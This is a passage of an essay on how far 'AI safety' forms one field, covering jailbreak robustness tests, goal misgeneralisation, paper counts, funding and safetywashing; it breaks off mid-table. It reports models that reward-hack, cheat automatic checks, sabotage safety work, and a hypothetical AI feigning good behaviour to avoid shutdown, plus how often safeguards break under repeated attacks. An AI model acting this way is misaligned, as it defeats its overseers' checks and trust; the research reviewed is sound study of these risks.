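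Greater capability alone did not produce this improvement. Across the models in a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The amount of effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. This is evidence against the hope that models will become robust as they get smarter, and a reason to work on robustness directly.

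Anthropic's defence is a separate set of classifiers that monitor conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improves on an earlier version by evaluating each answer together with the question that prompted it. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old version and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the numbers are so small that there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing 2 or fewer even if the new version were no better.

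The finished system is more convincing, because in 1,700 hours of testing nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it was not simply refusing everything. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that an intermediate version passed the same kind of test, and that experts outside the paid programme then broke it with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

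Safeguards on other companies' models vary widely in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR AI, reports tests of four models' safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attack would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

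Even at low rates like these, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, about 50 would give an even chance of success against the first model, and about 12 against the second. A company that notices and bans the account after ten attempts would limit the attacker's chance of success to 13% against the first model and 44% against the second. Robustness and Redwood Research's other precautions therefore work best together, because a more robust model takes more attempts to break, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

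### The coin at the end of the level

Distributional shift can cause problems without any attacker. The coin experiment mentioned at the start comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Langosco, Koch, David Krueger and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps, avoids enemies and earns its reward by touching a coin.

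During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In the test, Langosco's team placed it at random. The agents still jumped and dodged well, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end, and sometimes touched it only by accident. When the team trained other agents with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels, this failure became much rarer.

In the original training levels, agents earned the same reward for reaching the coin as for reaching the end. Testing an agent on any number of similar levels could not have shown which of the two it had learned to pursue. The altered test still leaves some doubt, because an agent that heads for the end of the level behaves much like one that keeps moving right.

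In another of the team's experiments, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agents still collected far more than they could use, treating keys as worth collecting for their own sake rather than just as a means of opening chests.

An agent can fail in a new setting because it loses its skills or because it uses them for the wrong goal. Standard benchmarks for distributional shift do not distinguish between the two, because they record only how often the model succeeds. Suppose two agents play 100 levels with the coin in a random place:

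| Agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin, but clumsily | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Skilfully heads for the end | 60 | 38 | 2 | 60% |

More practice at jumping would help the first agent, but it would make the second better at reaching the wrong place. The difference hardly matters in a game, but a powerful system that competently pursues a goal nobody gave it may do more damage than one that breaks down in a new setting.

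The tumour benchmark Camelyon17 has the same limitation. A classifier that does worse at a new hospital may have relied on some feature of the old hospital's slides, or it may just be bad at unfamiliar images. Its accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. For an agent, researchers can also measure where it goes when it misses the coin, but only if they have already thought of the rival goal. Langosco's team could anticipate that goal because they had arranged the levels themselves.

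### Was there a goal to misgeneralise?

Soares objects to the term "misgeneralization" in *Misgeneralization as a Misnomer* (2023). He imagines two AI systems that both make people happy during training. One cares about a concept of happiness that matches ours in everyday cases but not in extreme ones, so when it becomes powerful it locks people up and drugs them. The other never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other drives that happened to produce kind behaviour in training but stop doing so when it becomes more powerful.

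The word "misgeneralise" suggests that a system had the right goal and extended it badly. Soares thinks the word is misleading for both systems, and more so for the second, which he compares with primates. Evolution selected primates for leaving descendants, but they never pursued that goal, so the ones that became clever enough to invent condoms had not misunderstood it.

The distinction affects what researchers should try to fix. They need to make the first system's concept match ours even in extreme cases, but they need to make the second pursue the intended goal at all. Soares also mentions a system that has a different goal entirely and behaves well to avoid being shut down. A benchmark for distributional shift would be of little use against such a system, because the system could pass every test it recognised as a test.

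### Language models that learn the wrong lesson

Similar failures have since appeared in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the model had apparently learned something from the intention behind the code.

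MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a comparable effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks at Anthropic where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety work. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so an evaluation made up only of chats would have missed the problem.

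One remedy that worked was to make the safety training more varied, as researchers who study distributional shift would recommend and as had worked in CoinRun. Another was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not go on to misbehave more widely. This second remedy has no obvious counterpart in shift research on images, since a model that classifies pictures of tumours isn't told whether wrong answers are acceptable. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because MacDiarmid's team gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work.

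A success rate can also be misleading, because an agent that cheats by fooling the automatic check on its work gets full marks. Gray Swan therefore counts cheating separately, and found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

### What each side can claim

Those who favour treating this work as one field can fairly describe the misuse of language models as an adversarial robustness problem. They can also cite Nasr's results, in which people and methods from image research exposed safeguards that only seemed to work. On distributional shift, they can point out that varied training data reduced both the coin failure and the misbehaviour of Anthropic's experimental model.

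Most of the specific techniques support the case for separate names. Guarantees that a classifier withstands small changes to an image have not made any chatbot safer, and the best current safeguards rely on classifiers built for a particular kind of misuse. A paper that reports better accuracy on blurred or snowy photographs gives almost no evidence about a system's goals. To that extent Ray's complaint about the room of posters was justified, but these studies do not support his stronger claim that such work mainly makes models more capable.

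The argument about helper models is still unresolved. The Go programs show that a trained system can be superhuman and still keep a weakness despite repeated attempts to fix it. But experiments on Go cannot settle whether a reward model's weaknesses would make a more capable system dangerous or only worse at its job.

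## What counts of published papers show about the label

Several teams have tried to measure how much of the research called AI safety is about robots, noisy photographs or human extinction by counting papers. Their totals differ widely, mostly because they disagree about what to count.

### How to count a field

To count papers, researchers choose a collection and a method for selecting papers from it. The collection might be a database of journals or everything that certain conferences accepted. The method might be to search for a list of terms, have a person read each abstract, or give a language model written instructions. Researchers then test the method on papers they have labelled themselves.

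Search terms are easy to use but make many mistakes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, drew up 114 terms for AI safety and tested them on a hand-labelled sample. The terms matched 90.7% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the other papers. If 50 papers in 1,000 were about safety, a search with those error rates would return 45 of them along with 392 others. The rate of false matches must have been lower in the full collection, since the safety and ethics terms together matched only about 12% of it. Even so, Roytburg and Miller had a language model check every match.

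Researchers also report how often two raters agree, though some agreement is luck. Two raters who say yes to 80% of papers at random will agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agreed on 84% of papers, κ would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A high κ is evidence that two raters apply a definition in the same way, but the definition may still be a bad one.

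### What search terms bring in

In *AI safety* (2020), an early count of published papers, Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019. They used a separate query for each topic and adjusted the queries until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. Research activity rose markedly from 2015. Explainability contributed most to the growth. Adversarial robustness also grew strongly, while distributional shift and reward hacking were just emerging.

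These differences partly reflect the queries. The query for adversarial robustness was "adversarial examples", while the one for distributional shift required "distributional shift", "artificial intelligence", and either "generalization" or "safety". Many machine learning researchers write about distributional shift without mentioning artificial intelligence, so the search probably missed much of their work. The 90% target would not have revealed this, because it measures how many results are relevant, not how many relevant papers are missing. Juric and colleagues also left out verification, the research in which "safety" has its oldest technical meaning, because they could not find a query that gave clean results.

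Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read the papers they counted. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They kept 383 and rejected those that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use.

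The most common risk in these papers was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, followed by lack of monitoring. Unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing distributions were less common. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included the papers on superintelligence and extinction.

The search terms probably contributed to this ranking. "Robust" is the ordinary statistical word for methods that tolerate noise and outliers, so a search for it finds them whether or not their inventors had safety in mind. The search had no similar term for deception, reward hacking or extinction, so papers on those subjects were included only if they also used one of the three words or were found through citations. The databases also leave out forum posts and most preprints, where much catastrophic-risk research appears.

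The reading stage worked against this bias because it should have removed papers with no safety motive. The citation search also helped because it started from papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Still, the ranking is not a reliable guide to what researchers in the field care about most. Repeating the search without "robust" would show how much the ranking depends on that word.

A paper could also enter the review without containing the phrase "AI safety". The review is good evidence that a large and varied literature on safe and robust systems exists, which matters to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's argument for a broad field. It is much weaker evidence that the people writing these papers consider their work AI safety.

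### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference series between 2020 and 2025. They used search terms to narrow these to 11,831, then a language model to select the 6,442 whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. Ethics here means topics such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.925), and each agreed with the model more than 90% of the time.

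The team then labelled authors as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the search terms in their papers, and examined who had co-written papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, and they call this a schism.

Other numbers in the same paper make the schism look less severe. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% were mixed, although a single term from the other side was enough to count as mixed. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels, so there is some separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two communities.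 With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

The network also can't show whether the technical subfields work together. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "power-seeking" as well as "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution" and "explainability". A researcher who makes image classifiers robust and one who studies how to contain a superintelligence are both on the safety side, so no division would appear between them even if they had no contact at all.

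### The same papers under another definition

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) investigated whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability (including explainability) or general machine learning.

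Their deliberately narrow definition of safety covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose it because AI companies' safety frameworks use it to decide which risks require action. Their rules classify attacks on language models as safety but attacks on ordinary image classifiers as reliability.

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of these as safety. The new definition divided them as follows:

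| New class | Share of the 1,882 "safety" papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Ethics was far more stable, with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's 2,091 ethics papers keeping that label.

Careless classification is unlikely to explain such a large difference. When Silva and Oduro had a second language model reclassify a sample of their papers, the two models put an estimated 95% of papers in the same one of the four classes (κ = 0.85). Each team applied its own definition fairly consistently, yet the two teams agreed on little more than a quarter of the safety papers.

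The papers that moved to reliability reflect a disagreement about which work belongs to the field. Roytburg and Miller told their model that safety means making advanced systems robust, reliable and well behaved, a definition close to the one in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Silva and Oduro put robustness and uncertainty in a separate category so that ordinary gains in reliability would not count as safety.

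The 32.1% that moved to general machine learning are more surprising, because that class is for papers with no focus on safety, ethics or reliability. Silva and Oduro explain that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. Conservative methods typically learn from recorded data and avoid actions that the data doesn't cover. Papers about them often discuss distributional shift and out-of-distribution actions, which are both terms on Roytburg and Miller's list. Some work on constrained learners may have moved for a similar reason, since the quantity they limit need not involve harm.

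Even 27.3% may be too high, because it comes from a first pass in which the model kept doubtful papers. A stricter second pass removed 31% of all the papers the first had classed as safety. If it removed the same share here, fewer than one in five of the 1,882 papers would remain.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. The table applies the three written definitions to some typical papers.

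| Paper | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak of a chatbot | safety | safety | safety |
| An attack on an image classifier | safety | reliability | safety |
| A detector of unfamiliar medical scans | safety | reliability | safety |
| A test for racial bias in hiring software | ethics | ethics | safety |
| A proposal to license frontier models | ethics | safety | probably excluded |

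Only the jailbreak is safety under all three. ETO also normally excludes research agendas, a rule that would probably exclude *Concrete Problems*.

### Growth, and how much of it is about catastrophe

By Silva and Oduro's count, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when safety overtook ethics. The rise is too large to be just a result of how they classified papers, but their rule about attacks accounts for some of it. If a team attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025, its first paper would count as reliability and its second as safety, though both asked much the same question. Work on attacking or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers to 60%.

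Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3% of safety research, on the four topics that deal specifically with catastrophe: deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and control (ways to limit the damage a misaligned model can do). They conclude that the risks the field emphasizes in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This conclusion is too strong, because their scheme gives each paper only one main topic, and the 398 papers on alignment training and 113 on scalable oversight might also help to prevent a catastrophe.

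*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, based on a similar classification of 55,794 papers from three conferences between 2019 and 2026. The same four topics account for 101 of its 2,328 safety papers, or 4.3%. Including 2026 may explain part of the difference. The paper also found 298 papers on adversarial robustness, compared with Silva and Oduro's 127, so even similar definitions can differ on which papers count as robustness research.

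On their main question, Silva and Oduro found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition, which classifies most work on bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of 254 papers that focused on race, and found that only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to include such harm, but researchers at these conferences rarely describe it as a safety problem.

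### From under 1% to over 12%

Published estimates of AI safety's share of research vary by more than a factor of ten. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, estimated that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of AI research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 "safety and reliability" papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%.

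| Count | Collection | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | AI papers in a very large database | clusters on robustness, interpretability and learning goals from people | under 1% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | anything that helps systems work as intended, including less bias | about 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | ten conferences, 2020–2025 | risks from highly capable systems | 3.1% |
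| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | three conferences, 2019–2026 | much the same | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | safety and reliability together | 12.5% |

A percentage for AI safety means very little without the definition, the collection and the years. The narrow definitions in this table give larger shares than ETO's broad one, which is possible because the collections and years differ. If we count only 2020 to 2023, the share in Silva and Oduro's data falls to 0.9%, less than half of ETO's figure for a similar period.

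People often quote such percentages without these details. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* contrasted ETO's 2% with the prominence of safety in debates about regulation. ETO says its numbers are estimates and that people worried about longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind. Anyone who took the 2% as the share of research on catastrophe would probably overestimate that share.

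Comparisons between countries also depend on how safety is defined. ETO's *AI safety* attributes 21% of safety articles from 2019 to 2024 to organisations in the United States and 12% to those in China, but Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. Toner and Acharya had earlier found rapid Chinese growth in robustness research and much less activity in interpretability. A definition that excluded robustness might therefore make China's contribution look smaller.

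### What the companies published

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted far fewer papers and sorted them by hand. They looked for work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that could help build AI without large-scale misuse or accidents, and found 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback made up 39%, interpretability 24% and robustness 13%. "Safety by design", which includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour, had two papers. Control and the safety of interacting AI systems had none.

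The figures are now mainly of historical interest. They show that the developers closest to AGI published some work on robustness but hardly anything resembling the guarantees of control theory. They don't cover the companies' unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may keep research secret to deny competitors or attackers an advantage. They also had to correct their count because faulty code had left out relevant papers.

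Strauss and colleagues followed company research until March 2025 and found it increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses of released systems or the problems they raise, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. This supports Raji and Dobbe's complaint that technical researchers pay too little attention to the conditions in which people use a system, although Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

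### What titles and abstracts leave out

Most of these counts rely on titles and abstracts, where authors present their work as they want it seen. A robustness paper that mentions safety in one sentence may have little to do with safety, so Silva and Oduro also used their model to classify safety as a main goal or a side note. This was the model's least reliable classification. A second model gave the same label for 85% of papers, but κ was only 0.46 because both models usually chose "main goal". One of the two authors reviewed 34 of the disagreements and agreed with the original model's label in 29.

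The review was less favourable to the first pass. Of the 30 papers that the models disagreed about keeping, the original model had wrongly kept 18. Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal papers that both models misclassified.

Conference counts miss work published elsewhere. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the time it takes to write papers deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Much of their work appears as blog posts or reports. The small number of conference papers on control and deception may therefore reflect where people publish as much as what they study.

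The growth at conferences comes largely from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 from 2026. It probably missed some links, though not enough to reverse the trend. The count doesn't show whether mainstream researchers have joined the field, as Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped, or whether they moved to language models for other reasons and a classifier now labels their usual work as safety.

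### Do the subfields cite each other?

None of these totals measures whether ideas move between subfields. Co-authorship is a poor measure of this, because people can use a method without ever working with its inventor. Roytburg and Miller chose it over citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence.

Toner and Acharya's study comes closest. They searched a map that groups scientific papers into clusters by how they cite one another, looking for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained their safety terms. They then read titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant clusters, which left eight containing 15,197 papers. Robustness, interpretability and reward learning (inferring goals from people) had separate clusters. The largest cluster held 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. No cluster was mainly about safe exploration, although that was one of the search terms.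 They did not search for "distributional shift" because so many areas of machine learning use the term.

Another cluster of 1,268 papers covered the risks of advanced AI. Its four most-cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Concrete Problems*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Although *Concrete Problems* is a machine learning paper, its citations placed it with writing on superintelligence.

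This is the best evidence from any of the counts that the label covers separate literatures. But the clusters date from before August 2021, and most work on chatbots appeared later. Papers in different clusters can also cite each other, and Toner and Acharya did not report how often they do.

A direct test would count how many references in papers on jailbreaks lead to papers on image attacks and how many lead to *Concrete Problems* or *Superintelligence*. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* proposes an analysis of citation networks as future work. Someone would still have to read the citing papers, since a reference in an opening paragraph may be only a courtesy. Nasr and colleagues, for example, used lessons from image research to break language-model defences. A careful citation study could trace that influence, but in Roytburg and Miller's network their paper would look like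 safety researchers working with other safety researchers.

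## What the label does to funding and to claims of progress

Researchers can benefit from calling their work AI safety. Funders who worry about catastrophe may pay for it, and readers may take a better benchmark score as evidence that AI has become safer.

### The 2015 grants

After the Puerto Rico meeting, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for the first $6 million of Elon Musk's gift. Hibbard (2015) forwarded the call to a mailing list in *Request for proposals*. The institute sought projects that would increase AI's benefit to society "while avoiding potential hazards", in fields from machine learning to law, economics and public outreach.

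Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants and 37 won, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Kumar puts the planned awards at about $7 million, while the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a figure of $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

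The winners worked on very different problems. One project, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Three others aimed to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed using anomaly detection so that a system could detect when it was failing to cope with a new situation. Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on how an autonomous agent can estimate its own uncertainty. Other projects dealt with weapons and the economy. Open Philanthropy welcomed this variety because it thought nobody could yet know which research would matter for advanced systems.

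About 18 months into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. Of the 37 projects, it considered four especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others both promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients would quite likely have done similar work anyway.

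This is some evidence that the programme brought new people to the subject, but weak evidence that it reduced risk. The review counts 43 papers and 87 workshops that grant holders organised or took part in, which measure activity. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in its ratings. It was also not neutral, because it had helped pay for the grants and had later hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the programme.

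The experience left Open Philanthropy "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally address AI safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. This is the worry about dilution, from a funder that had read the applications, though its review doesn't give the number of such proposals.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a larger programme with Open Philanthropy. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave $5 million and listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

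The call is for systems that withstand extreme events and for ways to monitor them for unexpected behaviour. Its examples of undesirable behaviour include unjustified confidence on out-of-distribution inputs and "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is another name for goal misgeneralisation. Applicants had to meet requirements that would be familiar to a control engineer: state what safety meant for their system, list the assumptions it depended on, and test whether their methods achieved it.

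NSF would not fund research that increased safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy, a rule similar to the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so most work on adversarial robustness did not qualify.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. By their descriptions, they divide roughly as follows.

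| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control, monitoring and verification of autonomous systems | 4 | a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | learning with mathematical safety guarantees |
| Distributional shift and rare events | 2 | power systems under unexpected conditions |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | 1 | detectors for changing environments |
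| Generative AI | 2 | checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |

Money from a budget for advanced AI risk helped pay for research on robots, cars and power grids. Whether this was a good use of it depends on what the two funders would have paid for otherwise. Suppose Open Philanthropy could have spent its $5 million on research aimed directly at catastrophe, and NSF would have spent the other $15 million on something irrelevant to it. The partnership was then the better choice if more than a quarter of the $20 million went to work as useful against catastrophe as that direct research. Only two of the 11 projects are about generative AI, but some of the robotics research could apply to it too, as the safety filter did to text. If NSF would have funded the same research anyway, the partnership looks much worse, because Open Philanthropy added only its own $5 million.

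Grant holders must send NSF annual and final reports, which NSF shares with Open Philanthropy. The call and the announcement of the awards show that the label can bring money to the older subfields. Neither contains an evaluation of results, so they don't show that the money made catastrophe less likely.

### Comparing safety scores with capability

To apply its rule against ordinary performance gains, NSF needs a way to recognise them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed one. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. Hendrycks had the idea for the study, which extends an argument he and Mazeika had made earlier.

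Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results of each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results along which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The resulting single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results and ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

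The next step was to rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet as the measure of capability. For calibration, they used accuracy on the same test.

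| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (alignment) | answers that another model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena (alignment) | answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| ANLI (robustness) | correct answers to questions written to fool older language models | 0.82 |
| Human-written jailbreaks (robustness) | resisting the attack | −0.31 |
| PGD on ImageNet (robustness) | correct labels on attacked images | −0.42 |
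| ImageNet-A (closest to distributional shift) | correct labels on unaltered but difficult photographs | 0.98 |
| Brier score (calibration) | confidence close to the actual outcomes | 0.96 |
| RMS calibration error (calibration) | confidence that matches the rate of correct answers | 0.20 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. They did not test anomaly detection.

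Scores on ImageNet-A were almost entirely predictable from ordinary accuracy, although Hendrycks, Basart and others had created the benchmark to expose weaknesses that ordinary tests missed. In contrast, resistance to deliberate attacks, measured with PGD, did not rise with capability. The classifiers in that comparison had undergone adversarial training of very different strengths, and the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. This is evidence against Alex Ray's claim that training against small changes to a model's inputs mainly makes models more capable.

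Of the two calibration measures, only the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. For right-or-wrong predictions, the Brier score is the average squared error, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model beats the first even though their calibration is equal.

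### What a correlation of 0.9 means

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Two models' ranks differ by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With 26 models, the same correlation means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about three places. Someone who knew only the models' capability ranks could predict most of the safety ranking. A bigger model's higher score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that its developer made any special effort on safety.

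The correlation does not show how large the differences between the models' scores are. If the five models scored 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.5 and 90.4, the correlation would still be 0.9, even though the differences would be too small to matter. It also depends on which models are compared. Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and the correlation could be much lower among models of similar ability.

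A high correlation also doesn't show that safety research can't raise the score. If a new training method added ten points to every model's result, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. Capability may not be what raises the scores either, since companies that can afford larger models may also spend more on safety training.

### When a capability gain is also a safety gain

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure a real reduction in harm. If a better image model cuts a hospital's rate of missed tumours from 10% to 5%, the hospital misses 50 fewer patients in every 1,000 who have tumours. Those patients benefit whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger network.

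Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But if ordinary progress will improve a property anyway, they think safety researchers should usually work on something else, and developers should not advertise the improvement as a safety advance. They also point out that capability can reduce one risk while increasing another. On a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, where less knowledge counts as safer, the correlation between safety scores and capability was −0.88.

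This is a good reason for a funder to ask whether a problem will go away by itself. It is less convincing for a hospital that needs a better scanner this year, and somebody still has to do the research that improves ordinary models. A random score would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

Their conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" goes further than these results support. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether an answer pleases people or a judging model. A high correlation on these benchmarks shows that pleasing answers are a poor test of whether a system has the intended goals, as many alignment researchers already believed.

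The paper describes three ways safetywashing happens. Readers assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe capability work as safety to attract grants. The last is close to what worried Open Philanthropy. Ren and colleagues don't count how often any of these happens, but they give an example. One part of BBQ, a test of social bias, contains questions whose answers are in the text. BBQ's creators included this part as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind nevertheless reported it as a safety measure for its Gemma models. Scores on this part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

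### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Later studies also find that some safety scores correlate with capability and others do not. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had tested as a measure of alignment.

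Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Several groups of safety tests, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was negative. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

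Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. Tests of refusal, for example, did not consistently agree. Like the word "safety", a narrower label does not guarantee that two benchmarks measure the same thing. Refusal may consist of several different abilities, so weak agreement need not mean that the tests are bad.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that act as agents. They measured capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with three kinds of behaviour, first in models from 2024 and 2025 and then in a larger group.

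| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, first group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
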